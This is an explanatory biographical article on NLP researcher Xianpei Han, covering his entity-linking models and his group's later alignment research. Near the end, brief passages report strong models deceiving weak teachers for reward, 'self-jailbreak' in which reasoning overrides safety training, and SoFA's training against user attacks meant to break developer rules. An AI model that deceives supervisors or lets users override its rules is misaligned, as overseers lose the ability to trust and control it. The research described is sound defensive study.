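# Xianpei Han: from entity linking to the alignment of language models

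## Who is Xianpei Han, and what has his career been?

Xianpei Han (韩先培) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing. He is a researcher, a rank equivalent to professor, at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing, and deputy director of its Chinese Information Processing Laboratory. He became known around 2010 for methods that connect names in text to entries in a knowledge base. Around 2023 he and his colleagues turned to large language models, including how to align them and how to evaluate the reward models that developers use to align them.

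His early papers are about entity linking, the task of deciding which entry in a knowledge base a name in a text (a "mention") refers to. A knowledge base is a structured collection of entities and facts about them, often built from Wikipedia. The mention "Jaguar" should link to the manufacturer's entry in a car review, but to the cat's entry in an article about rainforests. Information extraction is the broader task of turning free text into structured records of entities, relations and events. From a news report of a takeover, an extraction system should return the two companies, which of them bought the other, and when.

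Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. Developers first train a large language model to predict text. Most alignment work comes after that, in post-training, when they train the model to follow instructions and preferences. They often start with preference data, which are records of which of several answers to a prompt someone judged better. A reward model trained on these records scores new answers in place of human judges, because a language model produces too many answers during training for people to grade by hand.

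### Education and posts

According to the copy of his profile on X-MOL, a Chinese directory of academics, Han studied for his bachelor's degree at North China University of Technology (北方工业大学) from September 2001 to July 2005. He then spent five years on a doctorate under Jun Zhao at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, finishing in July 2010. That month he joined ISCAS, another of the Academy's institutes, where he has spent his career.

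Han began working on entity linking during his doctoral years, before he came to ISCAS. dblp's *Xianpei Han*, his page in a widely used computer science bibliography, starts in 2007 with a joint entry to the blog track of TREC, an American evaluation of search technology. In 2008 he published an article in Chinese on finding the main content of a web page. In 2009 he turned to ambiguous names, with two conference papers and an entry, written with Zhao, to the entity linking task of the Text Analysis Conference, another American evaluation.

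He started there as an assistant researcher, became an associate researcher in December 2012 and a full researcher in October 2018. His 2011 entity linking papers reflect the move. He wrote one with both Zhao, his old supervisor, and Le Sun (孙乐), a senior colleague at ISCAS, and another with Sun alone. He presented the second at the June 2011 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Portland, Oregon, and reviewed the meeting for Chinese readers in *ACL HLT 2011会议评述* (2011), a two-page article in the *Journal of Chinese Information Processing*. The ISCAS repository lists the review under the institute's national engineering centre for fundamental software, a different unit from the laboratory he now helps to run.

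During his six years as an associate researcher, Han broadened his work from entity linking to the rest of information extraction. As first author he wrote mainly about relation extraction, which means working out from text how two entities are connected. He also worked with others on machine translation, search queries, and semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a formal representation that a computer can act on. His profile still lists his field as building large knowledge graphs (networks of entities and the relations between them) and information services based on them. That description fits his papers up to about 2020 much better than his recent ones.

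### The laboratory and Le Sun

The Chinese Information Processing Laboratory uses the initials ICIP in English. Its GitHub account, ICIP-CAS, lists an address in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Its projects there include ChatAlpaca, a collection of multi-turn conversations for training chatbots; a reading list on automated alignment, in which the training signal comes mostly from models, rules or environments, with little human labelling; and LiveMCPBench, a test of how well AI agents navigate a large set of software tools.

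Han's title of deputy director comes from a biographical profile. Le Sun may be the director, since he is the most senior of Han's regular coauthors and is most often listed last on the group's papers, but his X-MOL profile lists no office in the laboratory. According to the profile, Sun came to ISCAS as a postdoctoral researcher in 1998, after a doctorate at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and became a full researcher in March 2010, four months before Han arrived. In December 2011 he became vice-president and secretary-general of the Chinese Information Processing Society, the national association for the field. His background is in information retrieval and machine translation, and he and Feng Zhiwei translated Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* into Chinese.

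### Collaborators

Sun has been a coauthor on most of Han's papers since 2011. Hongyu Lin first published with Han in 2015, on a machine translation paper led by Jinsong Su, and Yaojie Lu followed in 2017, in a joint entry by ISCAS and the search company Sogou to the Text Analysis Conference. In 2018 the four of them had two papers on detecting events in text and related problems at the ACL meeting, both listing the authors as Lin, Lu, Han, Sun. By 2025, according to dblp, a typical paper from the group began with one or more newer names and ended with Lu, Lin, Han and Sun, which placed Lin and Lu among the senior authors rather than the lead ones. Ben He, who works on information retrieval, joined as a coauthor in 2019.

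Many of Han's other coauthors have come from companies. Xinyan Xiao and Hua Wu of Baidu, the search company, first wrote with Han in 2020, and with Lu and others they produced the group's best-known late work on information extraction. Bowen Yu and Yongbin Li of Alibaba first appeared as coauthors in February 2024, when the group began publishing on alignment. Debing Zhang of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, has been a coauthor since August 2024, including on the papers about reward models. Other Alibaba researchers, including Junyang Lin of the team behind the company's Qwen language models, have coauthored work on training models with little human supervision.

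### What his place in the author list shows

In this field the person who did most of the work usually comes first in the author list and the senior researchers come last. Han is first author on 12 of the 26 conference papers that dblp lists for him up to the end of 2017, but on none of the 107 from 2018 to 2025. (The one later item that lists him first is a report on an evaluation campaign he helped to organise.) The change came at about the time he was promoted to full researcher, and is what one would expect if he now supervises more than he programs.

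Since then, Han has usually been near the end of author lists but seldom last. Of his 23 conference papers for 2025 that dblp listed by the start of January 2026, he is last on one, second from last on six and third from last on nine. Sun is last on 12. The exact position means little. Two of the 2025 papers on reward models end with the same three senior names, in the order Han, Zhang, Sun on one and Han, Sun, Zhang on the other. Nothing about the work explains the difference, which may simply reflect a wish to give a partner company the last place.

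Han is the last author on some recent papers, which normally suggests that he led the supervision. In *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space*, Mo, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system of cooperating agents that explores websites and backtracks when a path fails. In *MemSearcher*, Yuan, Lou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent to keep a short running memory instead of its full history. Han is listed last on both papers, and Sun is also a coauthor of both.

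So the order of names is fair evidence that Han has belonged continuously to the small senior group behind this work, while the first authors have changed. It reveals little about whether he had a given idea, ran an experiment, or would defend every sentence of a paper with a dozen authors. Many papers include a note identifying a corresponding author, who answers for the work, or marking some authors as equal contributors. Such a note is a better guide to responsibility than the order of names, but it doesn't show who thought of what either.

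### Honours and service

Han's best-documented distinction is his time as a young scientist of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences, from November 2019 to October 2022. X-MOL lists it as a research project led by Han, which suggests that it brought funding as well as a title. His biographical profile also includes prizes from the Chinese Information Processing Society and selection for youth talent programmes.

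The same profile credits him with two awards for papers. One is a runner-up award at EDBT 2025, an international database conference. His only paper there, *DBCopilot*, describes a system that routes questions in ordinary language to the right part of a very large collection of databases. Tianshu Wang is its first author, and Han is fourth of seven. The other is an area chair award at the 2024 ACL meeting, which goes to an outstanding paper in one subject area. Han had four papers in the main proceedings that year, on commonsense knowledge, planning, what models learn from instruction training, and the damage that machine-written text may do to search engines. All of a paper's authors share awards of this kind, and Han was not the first author of any of these papers.

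Most of his professional service has been to Chinese institutions. He joined the board of the Chinese Information Processing Society in January 2016, when Sun was already its secretary-general, and became deputy head of its committee on language and knowledge computing in September 2017. He and his former supervisor Zhao were among the editors of the proceedings of CCKS 2018, the Chinese conference on knowledge graphs. He also co-edited the proceedings of CCL 2023 and CCL 2024, the national conference on computational linguistics.

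He was the first of 25 authors on the overview of the CCKS 2019 evaluation track, in which teams competed on shared tasks covering entities, relations, events and question answering. He also helped build datasets, including CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese legal cases for testing whether a program can predict judgments, and CUGE (2021), a general test of Chinese language ability.

### Uses of the research

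According to Han's biographical profile, the group's research has been used in Alibaba's Qwen models, Baidu's PaddleNLP (a free software toolkit for processing language), the voice assistant of the electronics maker Xiaomi, and projects for two state firms, the shipbuilder CSIC and the arms manufacturer NORINCO. The claims about Alibaba and Baidu are plausible because employees of both companies wrote papers with Han on closely related subjects. These joint papers show that the research was shared, but not how much of it reached a product. The author lists offer no comparable support for the claims about the two state firms.

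The official list of Han's grants includes one applied project, which he led from May 2019 to August 2020, on acquiring knowledge about the petroleum industry and building a knowledge graph from it. He also took part in, but did not lead, a larger national project on answering open-ended questions from big data, which ran from October 2017 to September 2021.

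## How did his entity linking methods work?

Han's main papers on ambiguous names appeared between 2009 and 2012, and two of them use the same example. "Michael Jordan" may be the basketball player Michael Jeffrey Jordan or Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. A reader who sees the name next to "NBA" knows that it refers to the basketball player. Many programs of the time distinguished such people by counting shared words. They treated the text around the name as an unordered "bag of words" and compared it with the words around another occurrence of the name or in a Wikipedia article.

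This fails when two texts about the same person use different vocabulary. Han and Zhao (2010) give an example in *Structural Semantic Relatedness*: "Michael Jordan is a researcher in Computer Science" and "Learning in Graphical Models: Michael Jordan" share no informative words except the name. People still connect them because they know that graphical models belong to machine learning, and machine learning to computer science. Counting words also ignores how famous each candidate is, and it doesn't help with a nickname such as "MJ" or a misspelling such as "Micheal".

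### Measuring how related two contexts are

Two of the papers Han wrote with his supervisor, Zhao, use knowledge from outside the text. Their task differs slightly from entity linking. The program sorts web pages that contain the same name into groups, one for each person, but doesn't have to identify the people. *Named Entity Disambiguation by Leveraging Wikipedia Semantic Knowledge* (2009) uses only Wikipedia. The 2010 paper adds counts of how often two named entities appear on the same web pages, and WordNet, a database of English word senses.

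For Wikipedia, the 2010 paper uses an existing formula by David Milne and Ian Witten. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of articles linked to concepts $a$ and $b$, and $W$ is the whole of Wikipedia, the relatedness of the two concepts is

$$sr(a,b)=1-\frac{\log\max(|A|,|B|)-\log|A\cap B|}{\log|W|-\log\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Concepts with many links in common score high. Machine learning scores 0.58 with statistics and zero with basketball.

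Han and Zhao then built a graph in which each node is a concept from the pages and each edge carries the strength of a direct relation. Many related concepts have no direct edge between them, so they defined a second measure that also counts indirect connections. A concept $i$ is related to a concept $j$ if the neighbours of $i$ are related to $j$:

$$S_{ij}=\lambda\sum_{l\in N_i}\frac{A_{il}}{d_i}S_{lj}+\mu A_{ij}$$

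Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the direct edge, $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $d_i$ is the total weight of the edges at $i$. The sum is therefore an average over the neighbours, weighted by the strength of their edges to $i$. The definition is recursive, but it has an exact solution. If $T$ is the matrix of the fractions $A_{ij}/d_i$, and we drop $\mu$ because it only changes the overall scale, then $S=(I-\lambda T)^{-1}A$. This adds up all the paths between two concepts, multiplying each path's contribution by $\lambda$ for each extra step. The best value of $\lambda$ in their tests was 0.6, so a path with two extra steps counts for 0.36 of its full weight.

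To compare two pages, the program averages $S$ over all pairs of concepts, one from each page, giving more weight to distinctive concepts. It then merges the most similar groups of pages until no two groups are similar enough to merge.

The test data came from two Web People Search evaluations and covered 109 personal names, each with the top 100 or 150 results from Yahoo!. The score combines how pure the groups are with how complete they are. The method scored 0.85, 0.84 and 0.86 on the three datasets, against 0.78, 0.74 and 0.77 for a bag-of-words baseline. Of the average gain of 8.7 points, about 2.3 came from using recognised concepts as features, without any relations between them. Direct relations added 2 more, and indirect paths through the graph added 4.3, about half of the improvement. The comparison did not include the 2009 method, so it doesn't show how much the new method improved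 on it.

### A probability for each candidate

Han had also started working on entity linking itself. *NLPR_KBP in TAC 2009 KBP Track* (Han and Zhao, 2009) describes a two-stage system that collects all the knowledge base entries a mention might refer to, then chooses among them. Han next developed a better way to choose, at ISCAS.

Han and Sun (2011), in *A Generative Entity-Mention Model for Linking Entities with Knowledge Base*, imagine how a mention comes to be written. A writer first picks an entity $e$ to write about, then a name $s$ for it, then the surrounding words $c$. The probability of the whole mention $m$ is the product of the three choices:

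$$P(m,e)=P(e)\,P(s\mid e)\,P(c\mid e)$$

The program computes this product for each candidate and links the mention to the candidate with the highest value. The formula assumes that the name and the context are independent once the entity is fixed. This is a simplification, because a sports reporter and a conference organiser may well use different forms of the same man's name.

All three factors come from Wikipedia's hyperlinks. An editor who links the word "NBA" to the article on the National Basketball Association has in effect labelled a mention by hand, and Han and Sun collected more than 23 million of these labels.

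The popularity of an entity, $P(e)$, is its share of these links:

$$P(e)=\frac{\mathrm{Count}(e)+1}{|M|+N}$$

$\mathrm{Count}(e)$ is the number of links to the entity, $|M|$ is the total number of links, and $N$ is the number of entities. Adding one to each count gives entities without links a nonzero probability. The player's probability was $8.21\times10^{-6}$ and the professor's was $7.50\times10^{-8}$, a ratio of about 110 to 1.

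The name factor, $P(s\mid e)$, needs more than counting. No link in the data used "MJ" for the player, so a simple count would make that nickname impossible. Han and Sun borrowed a method from machine translation, IBM Model 1, and treated each name as a "translation" of the entity's full name:

$$P(s\mid e)=\frac{\varepsilon}{(l_f+1)^{l_s}}\prod_{i=1}^{l_s}\sum_{j=0}^{l_f}t(s_i\mid f_j)$$

The name has $l_s$ words and the full name has $l_f$, $\varepsilon$ is a normalising constant, and $t(s_i\mid f_j)$ is the probability that word $f_j$ of the full name turns into word $s_i$. The index 0 stands for an empty word. A word may stay the same, be shortened to an initial, be dropped, or change into another word. The program learned from the links that "Michael" stays "Michael" with probability 0.77, becomes "M" with probability 0.008, and becomes "Micheal" with probability 0.000264. Because it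 learned these probabilities from all names together, it can apply them to a person whose nickname does not appear in the links.

The context factor, $P(c\mid e)$, multiplies together the probabilities of the terms in a 50-word window around the mention. For each term $t$ the program mixes two estimates:

$$P_e(t)=\lambda P_{e,\mathrm{ML}}(t)+(1-\lambda)P_g(t)$$

$P_{e,\mathrm{ML}}(t)$ is how often the term occurs near links to this entity, and $P_g(t)$ is how often it occurs in Wikipedia generally. The best $\lambda$ was 0.2, which gives four fifths of the weight to the general estimate.

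Suppose that a page mentions "Michael Jordan" with only two useful words nearby, "lecture" and "learning". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Player | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| $P(e)$ | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| $P(\text{Michael Jordan}\mid e)$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $P(\text{lecture}\mid e)$ | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| $P(\text{learning}\mid e)$ | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Product | $5\times10^{-14}$ | $1.6\times10^{-12}$ |

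The professor wins by 32 to 1, although the player starts out a hundred times more popular. If "lecture" were the only context word, the player would still win by about 6 to 1.

Han and Sun tested the model on two datasets. WikiAmbi, which they built, has 1,000 mentions taken from Wikipedia links, with an average of 6.7 candidates per name. The test set of the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC) has 3,904 mentions from newswire articles. The model linked 80% of the WikiAmbi mentions correctly, against 60% for a bag-of-words method and 70% for the best baseline, a system by Milne and Witten that learned to balance several kinds of evidence. On the TAC data it reached 86%, against 72% and 83%. The smaller lead on news text probably better indicates how the model would perform elsewhere, because WikiAmbi comes from the same kind of links as the training data. The model also scored four points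 higher than the best system in the 2009 TAC contest, which had taken place two years earlier.

Context mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 50% on WikiAmbi and 63% on the TAC data. Popularity alone got 39% and 60%.

### Linking all the mentions in a document together

The generative model links each mention separately, so in a text that mentions both "Jordan" and "Bulls", identifying one does not help identify the other. "Bulls" alone could refer to more than 20 entities in Wikipedia, including a football team in Belfast and a cricket team in Queensland, but on a page that names the basketball player, it is far more likely to refer to the Chicago team.

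Han, Sun and Zhao (2011), in *Collective Entity Linking in Web Text*, represented these dependencies in what they called a Referent Graph. Its nodes are the mentions in a document and the entities they might refer to. An edge from a mention to an entity reflects how well the entity's text fits the context, and an edge between two entities reflects how closely they are related. Evidence then spreads along the edges by a random walk. The paper draws on earlier work on random walks with restart, which in standard form repeat the update

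$$r^{(k+1)}=(1-\lambda)\,T\,r^{(k)}+\lambda s$$

The vector $r^{(k)}$ holds the evidence at each node after $k$ rounds. The matrix $T$ sets what share of a node's evidence goes to each neighbour, and $s$ is the starting evidence, which here belongs to the mentions. The restart weight $\lambda$ adds some of $s$ back in every round, so the result still depends on the document and doesn't just favour the entities with the most connections.

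In the example, "Jordan" sends evidence to the player and the professor, and "Bulls" sends it to the teams in Chicago and Belfast. The player and the Chicago team have a strong edge between them, so they pass evidence to each other and both end up with higher values than the other candidates. The final values are $r=\lambda(I-(1-\lambda)T)^{-1}s$. This has the same inverse-matrix form as the 2010 measure of relatedness, and it also gives long paths less weight than short ones. The 2010 method used its graph to measure the similarity of two pages, while the 2011 method used its graph to choose all the links in one page at once.

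In *An Entity-Topic Model for Entity Linking*, Han and Sun (2012) compared this method with others on IITB, a set of 107 web documents in which annotators had marked as many mentions as they could, about 161 per document. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are right) and recall (the share of true links found). The graph method scored 0.73. CSAW, an earlier system that also combined context with relations between entities, scored 0.69, and the generative model only 0.61. The generative model had high precision, 0.82, but found just 48% of the links. The test put it at a disadvantage because it was designed for the prominent names in a text, and Han and Sun had to lower its threshold to make it attempt the rest.

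### Adding topics

The 2012 model estimates context and coherence together, so that each can correct the other, whereas the graph method measures them separately before combining them. In the paper's example, a news item uses "WWDC", "Apple" and "Lion" to refer to a developers' conference, a company and an operating system. If "Apple" is probably the company, then the document is probably about computing, which makes "Lion" more likely to be the operating system. That in turn gives more weight to words such as "release" when the model re-estimates what "Apple" refers to.

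The model extends latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that treats a document as a mixture of topics. In the usual version a topic is a group of words that tend to occur together. In Han and Sun's version it is a group of entities. The imagined writer now works in this order:

1. The writer chooses a mixture of topics for the document.
2. For each mention, the writer draws a topic from the mixture, an entity from the topic, and a name from those used for the entity.
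3. For each ordinary word, the writer picks one of the entities already in the document and draws a word from its typical vocabulary.

The main change from 2011 is in the popularity factor. A single figure for the whole of Wikipedia gives way to one that depends on the document $d$, summed over the topics $z$:

$$P(e\mid d)=\sum_z P(z\mid d)\,P(e\mid z)$$

Before looking at the words next to a mention of "apple", the program gives the company a high starting probability if the document is about software, and the fruit a high starting probability if it is about food.

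The exact calculation is intractable, so Han and Sun used Gibbs sampling. The program starts with a guess for every topic and entity, then goes through them repeatedly, redrawing each one while holding the others fixed. To redraw the entity for a mention, it multiplies three quantities: how common the entity is in the current topic, how often people use this name for the entity, and a term that grows with the number of words in the document currently assigned to the entity. They trained the model with 300 topics on all 3,083,158 articles of the English Wikipedia, which took nearly a week on one processor core.

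On the IITB dataset, the model reached an F1 of 0.80, seven points above the graph method, mostly because of better precision. Without the context term it still scored 0.73, so topics and names alone did as well as the full graph method. On the TAC data, however, the three methods scored almost the same.

| Method | IITB, F1 | TAC 2009, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model (2011) | 0.61 | 0.86 |
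| Graph-based method (2011) | 0.73 | 0.838 |
| Entity-topic model (2012) | 0.80 | 0.854 |

Han and Sun attribute this partly to the TAC mentions, which are mostly prominent names with plenty of evidence around them. Coherence seems to help most with minor mentions, where the nearby words provide little evidence. The topic model also lacks a useful feature of the 2011 model, a translation step for working out that "MJ" could be Michael Jordan. It learns names by counting those already in use, with a small allowance for new ones.

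### Obscure and missing entities

All of these linking methods depend on how much Wikipedia contains about an entity, which could be very little. The professor's popularity of $7.50\times10^{-8}$ corresponds to a single link, since the denominator includes about 23 million links and 3 million entities. An estimate of his typical context from one passage would be close to worthless, and the heavy weight on general vocabulary only keeps that estimate from being wildly wrong. Han and Sun found that accuracy rose as they gave the context model more mentions of each entity, so the method was weakest on people and places that few articles link to.

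Many names in the news have no entry. In the TAC data, 2,229 of the 3,904 mentions (57%) had none, though the 2012 paper gives 67.5%. Other systems often trained a separate classifier to detect such cases. The 2011 model instead adds an imaginary entity, NIL, to the candidates. NIL gets the lowest possible popularity, and its name and context probabilities come from general language alone. If no real entity has a higher probability than NIL, the program leaves the mention unlinked. The model was right on 90% of the mentions without an entry, the same as Milne and Witten's system, and on 79% of those with one, compared with 73% for theirs.

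The other two methods relied only on a cut-off score, below which they treated the entity as missing. Han and Sun gave this as one reason the topic model did no better on the TAC data. The problem did not affect the model's result on IITB, because Han and Sun used only mentions that had an entry.

The 2011 model also gives all unknown entities the same NIL label, so it can't distinguish between two Michael Jordans who are both missing from Wikipedia. The 2010 method could have sorted their pages into separate groups. Han and Sun ended the 2012 paper with a plan to discover new entities from text and learn about them.

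### Later work with language models

Han's group returned to related problems once large language models were available. *Universal Referential Knowledge Linking* (2024) extends the task from names to claims. It uses one model to link a claim to the material it refers to, with a written instruction that specifies the kind of connection to look for. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2025) covers entity matching, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. It compares three questions to put to a language model: whether a given pair matches, which of two candidates is the closer match, and which candidate in a list is the right one. The paper favours choosing from a list, because the model can then weigh the candidates against each other, and it uses methods that need less computation to shorten the list first.

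## How did the group move from extracting knowledge to aligning language models?

Han's group came to alignment through information extraction. Around 2021 it began training language models to write extracted facts as text. That work led it to ask what such models have stored and what further training changes in them. By 2024 the group was publishing its own methods for further training.

### Extraction as writing

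Systems for extracting events usually worked in stages. One component found the names in a sentence, another found the word that signals an event (the "trigger"), and a third identified the role of each name. Each stage needed its own labelled data, and mistakes in one stage carried over to the next.

*Text2Event* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the stages of event extraction with a single pretrained language model, T5. Han is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. In one example, the model is given a sentence about a man who returned to Los Angeles from Mexico after bounty hunters captured him. It writes two bracketed records, one for the journey and one for the arrest, each with an event type, a trigger and the participants.

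Without constraints, a language model might generate a nonexistent event type or an incomplete record. Text2Event therefore uses a tree to limit what the model can generate at each step. After "Transfer", for example, the model can generate only "Ownership" or "Money". The model trains first on fragments, such as an event type and its trigger, and then on whole records. The training data only need to pair sentences with records, without a label on every word. Text2Event scored 4.6 F1 points higher than the best earlier text-generating system at identifying participants and their roles.

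Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Structure Generation for Universal Information Extraction*, extended the idea to entities, relations and expressions of sentiment. They reduced all of these tasks to two operations: finding a piece of text of a given type, and connecting it to another piece. The user puts the wanted types in front of the text, and the model writes only those. For the input "Steve became CEO of Apple in 1997.", the outputs look like this:

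| Request | Output |
|---|---|
| Entities | ((person: Steve) (organization: Apple) (time: 1997)) |
| The relation "work for" | ((person: Steve (work for: Apple))) |
| Events | (start position: became (employee: Steve) (employer: Apple)) |

The model, UIE, learned the format from Wikipedia sentences paired with records from Wikidata, a public database of facts. When the requests named only types present in the sentence, UIE tended to memorise the records, so Lu and colleagues mixed in absent types. Across 13 datasets, UIE improved on the best specialised systems by 1.42 points of F1, with much larger gains when there were few training examples. Labels such as "victim" were now ordinary words, so what UIE had learned about a word in one task could help in another.

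### What language models store

A language model that has learned the facts in its training text might make a separate knowledge base unnecessary. Fabio Petroni and colleagues raised this possibility in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They tested BERT, a "masked" language model, which learns by filling in blanks, and found that it recalled relations about as well as a knowledge base built by an automatic extractor with a perfect entity linker.

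Cao, Lin and colleagues disputed this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), which appeared in the same month as Text2Event. In the standard test, LAMA, a model completes sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". On average, the five most common answers to a relation, such as place of birth, cover 48% of its questions, so guessing common answers raises a model's score. Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with each answer to a relation equally common, which reduced the top five answers' share to 8%. BERT's five most common predictions still made up 52% of its answers on WIKI-UNI, compared with 58% on LAMA, and its precision fell from 30% to 16%.

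They also removed the subject, leaving "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the predictions still had a correlation above 0.6 with those for the full sentence. Some prompts scored well despite expressing the wrong relation. For where a person worked, "was born in" produced the right answer 40% of the time on LAMA, compared with 11% for "used to work in".

Putting examples in the prompt raised precision to 36%, mainly by indicating the type of answer needed. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer dropped in rank almost as often as it rose. A background passage raised precision from 35% to 64% if it contained the answer and slightly lowered it if it didn't. So BERT was a poor source of facts, at least when queried in these ways. The study did not test generative models such as GPT-3, so its result does not carry over directly to chatbots.

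### What instruction tuning teaches

In 2024 the group asked a similar question about instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from instructions paired with good responses. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, wanted to separate learning new facts from learning how to answer. They took multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and recorded how each model answered them before tuning. From these answers they built three training sets of equal size:

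- The *harmonious* set had questions that the model already answered correctly.
- The *incompatible* set had questions that it got wrong, with the correct answers.
- The *self-aligning* set had the same questions as the incompatible set, but with the model's own wrong answers.

The incompatible set gave the worst results. Models trained on the harmonious set scored 11 to 15 points higher on average, depending on the test. Models trained on the self-aligning set, where every answer was wrong, also beat those trained on the correct answers, by 5 to 10 points on average and in 45 of 48 comparisons. One of the widest gaps was on new engineering questions, where LLaMA-2-13B scored 55% after training on its own mistakes and 37% after training on the correct answers.

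Ren and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it already knows, and that training it on conflicting facts harms it. When they supplied the missing knowledge in the question, so the model could read it instead of learning it, average accuracy rose from 36% to 43%. Mixtures of the incompatible and self-aligning sets usually worked better than either alone, so agreement with the model's earlier answers was not all that mattered. Tuned models did best when they still ranked the options much as they had before tuning, though this correlation was significant for only two of the three models analysed.

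They also inferred that a weak model could guide the tuning of a stronger one, since the weak model would not need to supply knowledge. None of their experiments used a weaker model as the teacher, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. Still, the idea became part of the group's argument for automated alignment.

### The survey of automated alignment

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, June 2024) sets out that case. Han is tenth of the 13 authors, and the corresponding authors are Hongyu Lin and Alibaba's Bowen Yu, so the survey is better evidence of a shared position than of Han's personal views.

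The survey argues that human labelling fails in two ways as models improve. First, people struggle to write examples from which a model can still learn. The survey cites studies in which model-written data was already better in many respects than the work of ordinary annotators, so developers have to pay for experts, who are increasingly scarce. Second, people can no longer tell which of two answers is better, so their preferences stop guiding the model towards what they need. In 2024 there was some evidence for the first claim, but the second was mostly a forecast.

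Cao and colleagues sort the alternatives by where the training signal comes from.

**Inductive bias** means assumptions that let a model improve using its own output. One is that the more often a model gives an answer, the more likely that answer is to be right. A developer can therefore sample many solutions to a maths problem, keep the most common answer, and train the model on the reasoning that led to it. Other assumptions are that models can criticise and revise their own work, learn from examples in a prompt, split hard tasks into easier ones, and improve by competing with copies of themselves. In a debate, for instance, two copies argue opposite sides so that a less capable judge can see which is right.

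**Behaviour imitation** uses another model as a teacher. A strong teacher is convenient, but it limits how good the student can become. The survey also covers the reverse, "weak-to-strong" training. In an OpenAI experiment, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

**Model feedback** comes from a second model that evaluates answers. It may be a score (as with a reward model), a judgment of whether a solution or each of its steps is correct, or a written critique.

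**Environment feedback** comes from the results of actions, such as whether a program passes its tests or a simulated robot completes its task. The survey also includes simulated social interactions and principles gathered from the public. According to the survey, simulations leave out much of the real world, and a small group of participants may not represent everyone else.

The survey then discusses three questions about why these methods work. The first is what current alignment changes in a model. The survey cites Ren and colleagues, among others, who found that alignment mostly changes style and behaviour, but also studies in which training on a specialist subject did add knowledge. The second is why a model's feedback on its own answers helps. Some researchers think models can use knowledge when criticising that they fail to use when writing, others think the ability to criticise comes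 with learning to follow instructions, and others think it is largely an illusion. The third is why a weak supervisor can improve a stronger model. The usual explanation is that large models generalise well from limited supervision, but this doesn't establish where that generalisation stops.

Cao and colleagues write that "the necessity for human oversight remains crucial" to keep systems within ethical and social limits, although in the same passage they look forward to systems that revise their own alignment rules. In the conclusion they suggest that models may eventually do alignment research themselves, and point to OpenAI's plan to shift people from producing such research to evaluating it. That plan fits awkwardly with the survey's premise that people will find it increasingly hard to evaluate what models produce.

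### What the group means by alignment

A footnote in the survey defines alignment as "the post training process rather than steering the models", with the aim of making a model steadily more helpful. By this definition, training that improves a model's mathematics counts as alignment.

Many safety researchers use "alignment" for a different problem. They worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, perhaps while hiding this, and they ask how people could detect and correct it. That question could remain open even if a model scored well on every test of helpfulness. The two meanings overlap where a training method rewards deception or makes mistakes harder to see. The survey cites work in which strong models deceived their weaker teachers to gain reward, and it warns that competition between copies of a model could produce more deceptive and persuasive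 agents.

Two of the group's 2025 papers, both listed by dblp, are closer to this second meaning. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Ruoxi Xu, Lin, Han and others, concerns gaps between what models state and how they act. *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, by Yingzhi Mao and others including Han, concerns "self-jailbreak", in which a reasoning model's own reasoning leads it to override its safety training. The paper proposes a defence called Chain-of-Guardrails.

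### SoFA: putting rules above requests

Developers often control a chatbot with a written instruction at the start of the conversation. The user's messages are also instructions, so a user may be able to override the developer's. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SoFA*, trained models to give the developer's rules priority. Han is a corresponding author, with Yongbin Li of Alibaba. (The first author is Xinyu Lu, not Yaojie Lu, who led the extraction papers.)

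They began with 55 rules, each requiring a model to include a particular sentence in certain circumstances, such as at the end of any answer about diet. A model passed if it added the sentence when the rule applied and left it out when it didn't. No model passed for more than 40% of the rules. GPT-4 handled users who contradicted a rule better than GPT-3.5 did, but it did worse overall because it more often applied rules to unrelated questions.

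Their remedy was a training set written mostly by GPT-3.5:

1. Starting from a few examples, GPT-3.5 writes a large collection of rules and user instructions.
2. For each rule, it writes instructions to which the rule applies, instructions to which it doesn't, and "attacks" that urge the model to break it. It also writes new rules to fit existing instructions.
3. Before answering each instruction, it reasons about what the user wants, whether the rule applies, and whether anything conflicts. A fixed set of general principles ranks at least as high as the rule, and the rule ranks above the user.
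4. The model in training sees the rule, the instruction and the final answer, but not the reasoning.

The result was 20,361 rules and 42,151 instructions, including 8,088 attacks. To stop the model from memorising good answers regardless of the rule, Lu and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid r,i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y'\mid i)\right]$$

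The first term trains the model, with parameters $\theta$, to give the answer $y$ when given rule $r$ and instruction $i$. The second trains it to give $y'$, the answer of a model without the rule training, when given the instruction alone. The change in behaviour should then depend on the rule.

On RuLES, a test in which users try to make a model break its rules, a version of Llama-2-7B improved from 35% to 57% on the hand-written cases and from 22% to 38% on the systematic ones. Scores on general ability tests barely changed. To measure safety, the researchers used one general rule about being helpful and harmless, then took it away. These are the percentages of harmful answers from the same 7B model:

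| | Attack prompts, with rule | Attack prompts, no rule | Plain prompts, with rule | Plain prompts, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SoFA | 12.7 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| After SoFA | 6.6 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 11.1 |

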